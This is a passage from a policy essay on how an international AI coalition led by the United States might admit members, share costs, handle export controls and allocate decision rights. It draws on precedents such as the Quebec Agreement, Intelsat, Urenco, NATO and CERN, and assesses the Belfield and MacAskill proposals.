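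The point about legitimacy seems stronger than the one about verification. Since the strongest models are American, a coalition that inspected only its own members would see much of the danger. It would miss Chinese developers and whoever runs powerful open-weight models elsewhere, but so would a universal body unless their governments let inspectors in. Ryan concedes that verification in biology has a discouraging history. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention after a decade of work. He concludes that governments should start designing checks early.

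Most governments accepted the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons. This suggests that outsiders can accept unequal rules if they get something in return and take part in discussions of compliance. Besides the UN process on verification, Ryan wants the states most exposed to biological and cyber risks to have a central role in setting test standards. He also wants a body with authority beyond any one coalition to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This last proposal is by far the least likely to happen soon, because it would require the United States to let outsiders stop an American product.

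Amodei's answer is to expand the coalition gradually towards the universal membership he hopes for. A small group can agree quickly, which matters if powerful AI is near. The European Union shows that gradual expansion can work. Ten countries joined in 2004 after years of changing their laws to qualify, because membership was valuable and they believed they would get it. However, they had little say over the laws they were adopting, and candidates are not always admitted. Turkey became a candidate in 1999, began talks in 2005 and is still not a member. A state like Kazakhstan or Brazil would want to know whether it would be admitted or left waiting, and Ryan is right that it could not tell this from a hope of universal membership.

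### A rich autocracy with data centres

A wealthy autocracy that hosts very large data centres and meets every technical condition is a problem for both arguments. Suppose it tracks its chips, lets inspectors in, tests models to the common standard and keeps Chinese companies out, but also closely monitors its own population and allows no opposition.

The UAE, a federation of hereditary monarchies, is the closest real example. In 2025 it agreed with the United States on a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts, enough for the 2030 training run that Belfield describes. It joined Pax Silica in January 2026. The UAE has also worked with China on AI, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

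Ryan's reasoning about verification implies that the coalition should admit such a state. If the coalition refuses, one of the world's largest concentrations of chips may remain outside the inspection system, and the state has the money to look for another supplier. The implications of his reasoning about legitimacy are less clear. Ryan wants those who must obey the rules to have helped shape them, but a seat for the ruling family gives the people it rules no voice.

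Amodei's standards include rejecting AI-powered repression, so the state would fail on political grounds however good its inspections were. The coalition could defend and publish such a rule. But then it could not expand to any autocracy that keeps its system of government, and those governments would have no reason to follow the technical rules in the hope of joining. If the coalition waives the rule because the data centres are useful, it shows poorer autocracies, and poorer democracies waiting to join, that the conditions apply only to states with nothing valuable to offer.

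American practice so far is closer to a waiver. In The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026), Helberg praised the UAE's courage "in light of current events" when asked about the US-UAE AI partnership. According to a news item listed with MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, the United States relaxed its chip curbs on the UAE after the country's support in the conflict with Iran. If that support was the reason, the UAE got easier access to chips by being a wartime ally, a condition that inspectors could not check and other states could not plan to meet.

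The least bad solution is probably to separate the benefits of membership. Any state that accepted inspection could join the safety system and have a say in it, whatever its politics. Military technology and the most sensitive research would be shared only among members that also met the political conditions. An autocracy's data centres could run tested models for paying customers, while the coalition did its frontier training elsewhere. This would let inspectors monitor the chips without making the coalition's best systems depend on a government it distrusted. It would not free the autocracy's citizens, since the police could use open-weight models for surveillance anyway.

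### Design choices and their price

Several choices would make a coalition look less like a hegemon to outsiders. Each gives up some leverage over them.

| Design choice | What a non-member gains | Leverage the coalition gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Published entry criteria, with admission for any state that meets them | It knows what to do, and can challenge a refusal | Freedom to reward friends, or to hold up an applicant over a trade dispute |
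| A say for non-members in safety rules | Rules that reflect its own risks | Speed, and control over how strict the rules are; a rival's friends could water them down |
| Some benefits with no political conditions | Protection that does not depend on its foreign policy | Part of the reward for joining |
| Notice and outside review before any cut-off | It can build on the coalition's AI with less fear | The threat of an instant switch-off, which deters members from cheating |
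| Freedom to join a rival's organisation | Room to trade with both sides | A chance to deny the rival minerals and customers |

A coalition gives up least by publishing criteria if it intends to apply them. A government gives up more if it likes to use chips as leverage in unrelated disputes, as Washington has done since 2025. The criteria also need to cover departures, because a coalition that can expel members at will gives them little more security than a patron does.

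The coalition needs to limit which benefits it offers unconditionally, and it could choose them by whether they also protect members. Software patches, screening of synthetic DNA and early warning of dangerous models protect members too, because a plague or computer worm that starts in a non-member state can spread to them. The coalition loses almost nothing by giving these away. Conditions make sense for frontier chips, because a recipient can pass them on or use them against the coalition.

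Small states ask more openly for a say in safety rules than for any other concession. Balakrishnan called in October for governments, technology companies and the wider international community to develop common norms together, and CNA's *Small states must have say as world shapes new compact* (2026) took its title from the demand. The coalition could partly meet this demand by giving non-members votes on testing and reporting standards while keeping decisions about its own training runs. It would need to do so before writing the standards. The ten states that joined the European Union in 2004 could negotiate little beyond how long they had to comply with its existing rules.

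## What holds the coalition together

Members of the coalition would have disputes with one another. Each keeps its own budget, industries and voters, so at some point it may gain by paying less than its share, selling to the rival or making a private deal with it.

### Who pays

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why the United States bore so much of NATO's cost. They argued that deterrence protects every member once it exists, and allies can hardly withhold it from one that paid too little. Each government therefore buys defence until the next unit is worth less to it than it costs, ignoring what that unit is worth to its allies. A large country usually has more to protect, so it buys more even if it isn't being generous.

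Suppose two allies, one large and one small, want teams to trace smuggled chips. A team costs 10 a year, each extra team is less useful than the last, and the large ally values each team twice as much as the small ally does.

| Team | Worth to the large member | Worth to the small member | Worth to both | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 15 | 45 | Large member |
| Second | 24 | 12 | 36 | Large member |
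| Third | 18 | 9 | 27 | Large member |
| Fourth | 12 | 6 | 18 | Large member |
| Fifth | 8 | 4 | 12 | Nobody |

The small member would pay for two teams if it were alone, but in the alliance it pays for none, because the large member has already bought four and a fifth is worth only 4 to the small member. The large member gets two thirds of the benefit but pays the whole cost of 40. The allies also buy too few teams, since a fifth would cost 10 and be worth 12 to them together. Olson and Zeckhauser propose that allies split the cost of additions in proportion to the benefits. If the large member paid two thirds of the cost of the fifth team and the small member paid the rest, both would gain.

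NATO's figures for 1964 fit the theory fairly well. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal was poor and spent 7.7 per cent, but it was fighting to keep its African colonies, a private benefit that its allies did not share. Olson and Zeckhauser also allowed for an exception when countries feel in extreme danger. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American forces grew. Zeckhauser later added that the largest member can press the others to spend more, most easily when the sums are small. In 2025, after pressure from Donald Trump and three years of full-scale war in Ukraine, NATO members promised to raise defence and related spending to 5 per cent of national income by 2035. Either danger or American pressure could explain that promise.

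An AI coalition would have an advantage over NATO in deterring free riders, because it could withhold much of what it provides. A member that paid nothing could lose access to the best models, whereas NATO could hardly leave Luxembourg undefended while defending Belgium.

The burden of chip denial is harder to share fairly. Every member benefits if China's progress slows, but the cost falls on whichever country makes the restricted product, which may be a small one. Contributions also do not add up the way troops do. If the Netherlands and the United States stop selling a machine but Japan sells an equivalent, China still gets what it needs and Japanese firms get the orders. The supplier with the loosest rules largely determines how well the whole policy works.

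### Being left alone and being dragged in

Glenn Snyder's 1984 paper *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* describes two fears that pull an ally in opposite directions. Abandonment means a partner fails to help, or makes terms with the enemy. Entrapment means a partner drags the ally into a conflict over interests it does not share. A state that promises firm support is less likely to lose its partner, but the promise may encourage the partner to take risks. In July 1914 Germany backed Austria-Hungary, its only dependable great-power ally, against Serbia, and within a month it was at war with Russia and France.

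AI would probably worsen allies' fear of abandonment. Olson and Zeckhauser thought a large power could not credibly threaten to leave a small ally undefended, since the common enemy would gain if the ally fell. Switching off one country's access to a hosted model is a much smaller step, and the leader could reverse it the next day. In March 2025 the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine for about a week while pressing it to negotiate with Russia. A government that ran its cyberdefences on an American model could face the same kind of pressure.

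Sabotage could lead to entrapment. A country that hosted one of the coalition's main training sites would become a target for the attacks that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, even if it had no say in what the site trained. Rubin uses Snyder's idea of entrapment to argue that an ally may refuse its duty to defend a partner if it reasonably believes that the partner is very likely to entrap it soon and that it cannot make this less likely. NATO has said since 2014 that a serious cyberattack could count as an armed attack, but its members would still have to agree on whether a ruined training run was serious enough.

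The Dutch experienced both on a small scale in 2025. Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands, belonged to a Chinese company on an American trade blacklist. On 29 September, Washington extended the blacklist to subsidiaries. The next day, the Dutch government took powers over Nexperia's management. The government said it was acting on its own concerns about how the owner ran the company. But court documents showed that American officials had earlier told it the Chinese chief executive would probably have to go if Nexperia wanted an exemption. China then blocked exports of the chips that Nexperia finished in China, and carmakers in several countries ran short. In November, Washington suspended the subsidiaries rule as part of a truce with Beijing, and the Dutch suspended their order soon afterwards.

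### Separate deals

Every member of a denial scheme has something to sell that China wants, and the price rises as other suppliers withdraw. Suppose refusing to sell costs a supplier 5 in lost sales, and a delay in China's progress is worth 12 to it, but the delay happens only if all the suppliers refuse. The supplier gains by refusing if it thinks the chance that all the others will refuse is above 5/12, or 42 per cent. With three other suppliers, each 80 per cent likely to refuse, that chance is 51 per cent (0.8³), so it refuses too. If it thinks each is only 70 per cent likely to refuse, the chance falls to 34 per cent and it sells.

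A small loss of trust can undo the coalition, and the conduct of its leader, the United States, matters most. When Washington approved H200 sales in return for a share of the revenue, it gave every other government a reason to trust it less. The United States and China also set up a bilateral AI dialogue, although US allies supply much of what is at stake in it.

Smaller members make their own deals too. In January 2026 Canada agreed to let in a quota of Chinese electric cars at a low tariff, and expected China to cut its tariffs on Canadian canola in return. Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on Canadian goods if Canada went further. The United States, the coalition's leader, had helped push Canada toward China with tariffs that hurt Canadian exports.

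### Britain and the atomic bomb

The wartime atomic project is the closest precedent for a joint AI laboratory, and Britain joined it as the junior partner. British scientists were ahead in 1941, when Roosevelt suggested that the two countries coordinate their work or even conduct it jointly. Churchill took about two months to reply, and the programmes stayed separate. By the summer of 1942 the Americans had overtaken the British. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, warned Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset" and that Britain should agree a merger while it still had something to offer.

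Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, thought the United States was doing 90 per cent of the work on the atomic bomb, and at the end of 1942 Roosevelt agreed to restrict the information Britain received. Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans then stopped sharing altogether. British officials looked into building a bomb alone. They estimated that this would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and that the bomb would probably come too late to affect the war in Europe.

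Roosevelt and Churchill promised in the *Quebec Agreement* (1943) that neither country would use the bomb against the other. Each also needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to share information about it with third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would oversee the work. In return, Britain let the American president set the terms on which it could use the technology commercially after the war. The United States followed the consent rule before bombing Japan, and a British representative formally approved the bombing in July 1945.

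A year later, Roosevelt and Churchill signed another note promising to continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat unless both governments ended it. Roosevelt died in April 1945. When the British raised the note that June, the Americans could not find their copy, and Stimson had to ask London for a photocopy.

The cut-off began before Congress passed any law. A memorandum by the State Department official Gordon Arneson, in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, describes how the United States narrowed its promise to cooperate. In November 1945 Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a statement that called for "full and effective cooperation". Britain then asked for help building a plutonium reactor, and Truman replied that the phrase covered only basic science. American officials also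 worried about sharing plant designs with a country so exposed to attack. The McMahon Act, which Truman signed in August 1946, made the refusal law by forbidding the government to share nuclear information with any other country. Few in Congress knew about the Quebec Agreement. Senator Brien McMahon, the act's namesake, told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if Congress had seen the agreement.

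Britain recovered some leverage because it had uranium. The two governments had been splitting new ore equally since 1946, and by late 1947 ore was piling up in Britain while the American programme ran short, so Washington reopened talks. Under the deal of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and Britain got information exchanges in nine areas. The deal also replaced the Quebec Agreement, so Britain lost its right to consent. Arneson noted that the Americans shared less in practice than the British wanted. Britain tested its own atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957, and in 1958 Congress changed the law so that the two countries could share weapons information again.

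Roosevelt and Churchill's secret promise of nuclear cooperation was easily lost, so a coalition agreement on AI would need legislation or a ratified treaty to survive a change of president. Britain's ideas gave it no leverage once the Americans had them, but uranium ore did, because the Americans needed more every year. Britain regained a close partnership only after showing that it could build nuclear weapons alone, an option that few members of an AI coalition would have.

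### Dutch and Japanese controls

The Netherlands and Japan joined the controls on chipmaking equipment in stages. The Dutch government had withheld a licence for ASML's EUV machines since 2019, at American urging. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales by its own toolmakers, which then complained that foreign competitors could take their customers. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023 but did not publish its terms. Japan began to require licences for 23 types of equipment in July, and the Dutch did the same for the more advanced DUV machines in September.

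Nobody outside the talks knows what persuaded the Dutch and Japanese governments to adopt export controls. Both accepted that advanced chips have military uses, and both rely on American protection. Washington could also have applied the foreign direct product rule to their companies. Writing national rules kept the decision formally in The Hague and Tokyo. In December 2024 the United States exempted both countries from a new extension of its law because they had similar controls, and this exemption made cooperation more attractive than resistance.

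The first export controls cost ASML less than its shareholders had feared. Chinese factories hurried to buy the machines they were still allowed, and China's share of ASML's revenue rose from about 14 per cent in 2022 to about 36 per cent in 2024. It was still nearly a third in 2025 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). These sales made the policy easy to accept, but they also gave China more of the chipmaking capacity that the controls were supposed to limit.

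The MATCH Act would cost far more. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese news report, cites JPMorgan's estimate that ASML could lose 10 per cent of its forecast revenue for 2028, and adds that Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon in Japan face the same pressure. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk. Even $9 billion is less than 1 per cent of annual US defence spending, so a coalition that valued the controls could afford to compensate the firms. Most coalition plans instead reserve benefit sharing for countries without frontier developers.

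The Dutch have fought the bill since the summer. By June their ministers had made two visits to Washington over it, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In November the trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might lose all its Chinese business (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales to*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. Germany has its own stake because two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German, according to Xinhua. Members of the Dutch parliament have since written to Congress, arguing that the bill would undermine the advantage it is meant to protect (The Hague Insider, *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink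 MATCH Act over*, 2026). A European official quoted in the Taiwanese report said that the White House, when asked, had described the bill as Congress's initiative.

The objection is about both money and who decides. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls rather than impose them, and offered closer coordination. He also said that nothing was leaking through European controls, which is true only in that companies have followed them. Washington is right that ASML's remaining legal sales weaken denial. But if it forces the Dutch to end those sales, they and other governments will conclude that cooperating in 2023 did not protect the Netherlands from compulsion in 2026.

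Hsiao (2026) reported in June, in *China adds 40 Japanese entities to export control and watch lists*, that China had put 40 Japanese organisations on these lists. In September, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports of key chipmaking* (ABC News, 2026) described Chinese measures against a Japanese chemical that chipmakers use. Both steps came during a dispute over Taiwan and were not a response to the equipment controls, but they show how much one member can suffer alone. A coalition could agree in advance to share such losses, for instance by buying the goods that China refuses.

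### What the smaller members hold

The United States cannot yet build frontier AI without its allies. How long each ally's leverage lasts depends on how soon the United States could replace what that ally supplies.

| What the leader needs | Main holders | Could it find a substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines, parts and servicing | Netherlands, with German optics and lasers | Not for many years |
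| Chip manufacture | Taiwan | Partly, as TSMC expands in Arizona |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Partly, since the American company Micron also makes it |
| Researchers | Britain, Canada, many others | Probably soonest, as AI does more of the research |
| Sites and electricity | Canada, Scandinavia, Australia | Yes, from the Gulf states among others |

A cut-off would act slowly in the fields where allies look strongest. If Taiwan and South Korea shipped the United States no AI chips for a year, the American project would keep running the chips it already had. Assuming that compute normally grows 2.5-fold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, the project's effective compute would grow sixfold that year instead of fifteenfold, leaving it about four months behind where it would have been. That delay could matter a great deal in a close contest with China, but it would also help China,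 so allies worried about China would hesitate to cause it.

The holders would also hurt themselves. American customers provide most of TSMC's revenue, and Taiwan depends on the United States to deter an invasion. Even ASML is exposed, because it makes the light source for its EUV machines in San Diego.

Olson and Zeckhauser argued that small allies often bargain well, because the large ally cares more about the common effort and has less to gain from pressing them for a small contribution. That may hold while the coalition is racing, when Washington would rather pay the Dutch than lose access to ASML's machines, but it becomes doubtful once the leader has AI that can do most research. Such AI could help American firms design rival machines, and better algorithms would reduce the need for new chips. The AI could not quickly reproduce the thousands of specialised suppliers behind an EUV machine,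 so Dutch leverage would probably fade over years. But a leader that expected this could refuse concessions and wait.

Anderson's advice to Churchill therefore applies to these countries too. They would do best to trade what they have early, for something the leader cannot easily take back. Written promises of access are weak. A training cluster on a member's own soil is better, since the host can cut the power. *Global Compute and National Security* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), recommends bringing in Australia and Britain as frontier partners to relieve American shortages of energy and sites. That would suit both sides, although the host could shut down only the computers on its soil, and the model might also be running elsewhere.

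### A coalition without the United States

Relations between Washington and its allies have worsened enough that some allies are considering acting without it. In 2025 the Trump administration put tariffs on almost all of them, and in January 2026 Trump threatened eight European countries, including the Netherlands, with further tariffs because they opposed American claims to Greenland, a Danish territory. He dropped that threat within days. The same week, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, urged middle powers at Davos to act together. CNAS had already warned that relying too much on restrictions could alienate allies, and reported that some were calling for AI compute from outside the United States.

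Building a frontier model together would be the most ambitious response. Europeans often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, or Airbus as precedents. But Airbus, which European governments set up in 1970, didn't deliver more aircraft than Boeing until 2003, and an AI project would not have 33 years to catch up. By Epoch AI's count, about 18 per cent of the world's AI compute is outside the United States and China. If one project had all of it and knew the best American methods, it would be about 5 months behind at 24-fold annual growth. But American companies own many of those chips. With a quarter of that 18 per cent, the project would be more than 10 months behind, and its model would probably be weaker than Chinese ones that anyone can download.

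Bargaining as a group looks more promising. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany could agree to refuse new American controls unless they got a share in the benefits and a say in the rules. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument lets it answer such pressure with restrictions on trade, investment and services. Several politicians called for its use over Greenland, but the EU never triggered it because its members disagreed about the risk of losing American protection. Losing that protection would be even worse for Taiwan.

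Some opponents of superintelligence want middle powers to go further and use what they supply to the chip industry to push both the United States and China into an agreement to stop. This aim is closer to Scher and colleagues' halt than to Amodei's lead. Taiwan and South Korea would have to confront the United States, which protects them, and China, their largest neighbour, at the same time. A less ambitious group could pay for its own safety testing and keep enough compute to run good open-weight models. Its members could then fall back on those models if the United States cut them off, and could refuse bad terms more easily if it did not.

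## Who decides inside the coalition

Smaller members that trade their leverage early could ask for money, access to models, or a say in what the coalition does. Decision rights determine which members decide on training, release, military use, halting and admission. They also affect how easily one government could use the coalition's systems for its own purposes.

### Six decisions and four rules

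A joint AI project would have to make at least six kinds of decision:

- starting a large training run
- releasing a model to customers, or publishing its weights
- using a model for military purposes
- halting a run or withdrawing a model
- admitting or expelling members
- dividing the benefits, such as computing time and profits

Requiring wide agreement for every decision would make the project slow to start dangerous work and also slow to stop it. If members cannot agree to start a run, it does not happen, which suits the cautious, but if they cannot agree to halt one, it continues. A coalition that worries about losing control of its systems would want it to be hard to start a run and easy to stop one.

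| Rule | Likely speed | Whom it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader decides after consultation | Hours or days | The leader, and everyone else in an emergency | Partners can only object or leave |
| Weighted voting with a simple majority | Days or weeks | Members with large shares | A member with over half the votes decides alone |
| Supermajority | Weeks or months | Partners whose votes the leader needs | Some small members may rarely affect the result |
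| Unanimity | Months or years | Every member, however small | One member can hold up the rest, who may then leave |

Stopping can also be too easy. Suppose nine governments can each halt a run alone, and each has a 5 per cent chance per year of doing so by mistake or to extract a concession. If they act independently, the chance of at least one needless halt in a year is 37 per cent (1 − 0.95^9). If a halt takes two governments, the chance falls to 7 per cent. Requiring two loses little safety, because if each government independently has an even chance of noticing a real danger, at least two of the nine will notice it 98 per cent of the time. That figure would be lower if the governments all relied on the same test results, since they would tend to miss the same dangers.

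### Why votes and power differ

Suppose the United States has 50 votes out of 100, partner A has 20, and partners B and C have 15 each. The Banzhaf index measures each member's voting power. It is based on every combination of members that could pass a motion. A member is decisive in a combination if the motion would fail without it. A member's index is the number of combinations in which it is decisive, divided by the total of these counts for all members.

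If a motion needs 51 votes, the United States can pass it with any one partner but not alone. Seven combinations of members can pass the motion, and the United States is decisive in all of them. Each partner is decisive only when it is the sole ally of the United States. If a motion needs 66 votes, five combinations can pass it. The United States is decisive in all five, A in three, and B and C in one each.

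| Votes needed | United States (50) | A (20) | B (15) | C (15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 70% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 66 | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 71 | 40% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

A member's votes give it power only when they can turn a losing side into a winning one. A has a third more votes than B, but the two have equal power at a threshold of 51. At 66, A has three times as much power as B, because the United States and B together fall one vote short. If the United States had 51 votes instead of 50, it could pass anything alone at a threshold of 51, and its partners would have no power.

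From 1958, Luxembourg had a vote in the European Economic Community that could not affect the outcome when ministers voted on the Commission's proposals. A motion needed 12 of 17 votes. Luxembourg had one, and every other member had two or four. The others' votes always added up to an even number, so Luxembourg's vote could never raise a total from 11 to 12.

The index overstates the partners' influence because it treats every combination of votes as equally likely, when a government that depends on American protection will often vote with Washington. It also ignores what members could do if they lost a vote.

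### Intelsat: a majority with limits

The best-documented case of weighted voting in a strategic technology is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, recommends it as a precedent. The United States had the technology to act alone, but it chose partners mainly to win a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union and because the telephone company AT&T might otherwise have built a network for rich countries only.

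The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Foreign Office, 1966) based votes on expected use of the system, which gave the United States about 61 per cent. Members were to aim for unanimity and otherwise decide by majority. On fourteen important matters, the votes in favour also had to exceed the largest member's share by at least 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members had not agreed within sixty days on certain urgent matters, including launches and contracts, the requirement fell to 8.5 points. Europe could delay those decisions but could not block them permanently if the other three sided with the United States.

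Members took most decisions unanimously, perhaps because the Americans listened or because partners gave way when they expected to lose. Some important choices also predated the voting rules. For example, COMSAT, the American company that managed the system, ordered the first satellite before the agreement existed.

Intelsat's rules did not stop its system from covering the whole world by 1969. But a sixty-day wait would use up a quarter of an eight-month lead in AI. Intelsat also avoided the hardest of the six decisions, because armed forces built their own satellites. An AI project could not separate military from civilian use as easily, because the same model can serve both.

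A permanent agreement took effect in 1973. Its text, the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), limited each member to 40 per cent of the votes on the governing board. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with at least two thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their voting shares. The United States could no longer block such a decision without the support of three other governors.

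The American government agreed to renegotiate later in exchange for speed and early control, partly because it expected its technological dominance to fade. A leader in AI might instead expect its dominance to grow. If it does, the leader will have less reason to honour a promise to share power later, so the commitment problem also arises between allies.

### Urenco: a veto and the threat to leave

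Unanimous decision-making has worked in a commercial venture. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands founded Urenco under a 1970 treaty to enrich uranium for power stations (UK Foreign Office, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). A committee with one vote per government decides unanimously on exports, technology transfers, the location of major plants and changes of ownership. It has no role in daily operations, according to Urenco's *Governance*, so a single veto cannot stop the company's ordinary work. By the end of 2012 Urenco had nearly 30 per cent of the world enrichment market, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

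A dispute over Brazil tested how effective the veto was. Brazil was a military dictatorship that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In March 1976 the Dutch government agreed to supply it with enriched uranium, but members of the Dutch parliament wanted tighter controls on the plutonium that Brazil could extract from the used fuel. According to Bannink of the Laka Foundation, a Dutch documentation centre critical of nuclear power, Britain and West Germany threatened not to renew their enrichment treaty with the Netherlands in 1981, and West Germany also warned that it might build an enrichment plant at home.

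The CIA's *National Intelligence Daily* judged in February 1978 that the Dutch had little leverage, because their partners would probably supply Brazil anyway, even at the risk of destroying the consortium. The Dutch parliament approved the exports in June, more than two years after the dispute began. The Dutch did win some terms, though weaker ones than they had hoped for. Brazil had agreed to store the plutonium under international rules or, if none existed, under terms to be settled with the three governments (Hansard, *Brazil uranium supplies*).

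Britain and West Germany could threaten to leave Urenco because each had developed its own centrifuges. In an AI coalition, the United States could make the same threat, and most partners would be worse off than the Dutch, who at least had the technology. Partners in Eurodif, Urenco's French-led rival, received some of the enriched uranium but had no access to the enrichment technology. A country with only hosted access to the coalition's models would be in much the same position.

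### NATO: consensus when there may be no time

A coalition may have to decide on military use within minutes, a problem Intelsat and Urenco did not face. NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, which includes every NATO member except France, decides by consensus. NATO says the allies keep political control of its nuclear deterrent at all times. Majnemer (2025), in *A Nuclear Veto?*, argues that the allies have few practical means of stopping the United States from using the nuclear weapons it stations in Europe. Majnemer sees a trade-off between consensus and credibility, because an enemy would fear these weapons less if allies could block their use.

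The United States and Britain promised in Athens in 1962 to consult their allies before using nuclear weapons, "time and circumstances permitting". Hansard (1980) records a member of parliament asking who would decide whether time and circumstances permitted. The defence secretary, Francis Pym, replied that it would not be in the public interest to reveal the details.

The Athens meeting also produced guidelines on how much consultation would be possible, which are the more useful precedent for AI. Members could vote in advance on what the coalition's systems may do in self-defence, such as disconnecting an attacked network, and leave the leader to apply those rules in an emergency. Any other action, above all an attack on another state, would need consent, as the Quebec Agreement required for using the atomic bomb. A government could still stretch the definition of self-defence, but it would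 have to explain itself to allies who had helped write the rules.

### CERN: one country, one vote

At CERN, each member state has one vote whatever it pays. Germany contributes about a fifth of the budget and has the same vote as Slovakia. Most decisions need a simple majority, some need two thirds, and admitting a new member requires unanimity.

CERN's member states had equal votes, but they still argued for years in the 1960s over where to build a much larger accelerator. Several countries offered sites, and Britain, one of the largest contributors, announced in 1968 that it would not take part. In 1971 the members agreed to build beside the existing laboratory, and Britain joined after all. The physics research could be postponed, but an AI coalition that argued about a site for several years would lose its whole lead.

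Belfield sees a larger difference in that CERN is meant to make decisions on scientific grounds, whereas frontier AI has military uses. CERN's founding convention forbids it to do military work, so the United States had little reason to seek control over it. CERN's rules might suit a joint laboratory for safety research better than one that builds the most capable models.

### Two plans for a joint AI project

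Belfield considers consensus, one vote per state, and votes weighted partly by contributions, as at the International Monetary Fund. He expects the American government to reject all three, because each risks deadlock or could leave it outvoted. His partnership therefore gives Washington the final say and allies only what the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit, meaning they could complain or leave.

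The F-35 programme, Belfield's model for the partnership, shows that a partner's contributions may not protect its place. In 2019 the United States removed Turkey, which had bought Russian air-defence missiles, although Turkish companies made hundreds of parts and Turkey said it had paid $1.4 billion. The other partners got an aircraft they could not have built alone, so a leader's control can still leave them better off. Belfield would also put the partnership's computers in the United States, under American security. A partner that left would lose access to computers it had helped pay for, so the threat of leaving would weaken as the project grew.

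MacAskill's plan, set out in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives partners formal votes. It proposes nine founders: the United States, its Five Eyes intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries important to the chip supply chain (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). The United States would hold 52 per cent of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15 per cent between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models themselves would split 10 per cent, and later investors could buy the remaining 23 per cent.

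A simple majority would settle most questions, and the United States would hold a majority of the votes, so it could decide them alone. MacAskill accepts this because he doubts that the United States would join otherwise. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, so any four of the eight founders other than the United States could block one. These decisions include which company builds the AI, what limits to place on the values it is trained to follow, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

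That protection is weaker in the draft treaty that accompanies the plan, which omits the founders' test and requires only two thirds of the vote share. Companies could buy up to 23 per cent of the shares but would get no votes. If they bought all of them and only voting shares counted, the United States' 52 per cent stake would give it 67.5 per cent of the vote, enough to take even major decisions alone. The founders' test would therefore protect partners more than a few extra points of equity would.

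The list of major decisions also leaves out starting and halting a training run, and it covers military use only if "deploy" includes it. Members would agree on a safety policy for development by a two-thirds vote, which could limit training runs indirectly. Partners would do better to list all three decisions explicitly, with a much lower voting threshold for halting a run.

### Who holds the machines

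A vote to halt has no effect if the country that hosts the data centres ignores it. The host can send police, change the passwords and order the staff to continue. It could also leave the data centres in private hands and take the benefits through taxes. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes letting people around the world own shares in private AI companies. This model is compatible with higher taxes on very large gains, but not with rates close to 100 per cent, which would be confiscation.

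A host country can disrupt an ally's base on its territory. After an attempted coup in July 2016, Turkey cut mains electricity for about a week to the Incirlik air base, where the United States probably keeps nuclear bombs. The base ran on generators, and the bombs had coded locks. President Kennedy had ordered such locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, partly out of fear that an ally's soldiers might seize one.

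MacAskill would put half the project's computing capacity outside the United States. This would give partners control of that half, but it might not deter the United States from seizing the project. At the 24-fold annual growth used earlier, losing half its compute would set the United States back only about 2.6 months, a delay that a government expecting a decisive lead might accept. The deterrent would be stronger if partners could run the same model on their half, because a seizure would then leave two powers with equal systems. Belfield warns that spreading a project over several sites costs more and makes it harder to secure and monitor.

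Each founder would also have access to a kill switch. If any one of them could use it alone, every run would in effect need unanimous consent to continue, whatever the voting rules. A host can block an "off" signal by cutting a cable, but would have more trouble defeating a chip that stops unless it keeps receiving permission, a design Belfield calls remote enforcement. That design would also let a partner shut down hospitals and power grids that relied on the project's models, so members would probably want to limit it to the training clusters.

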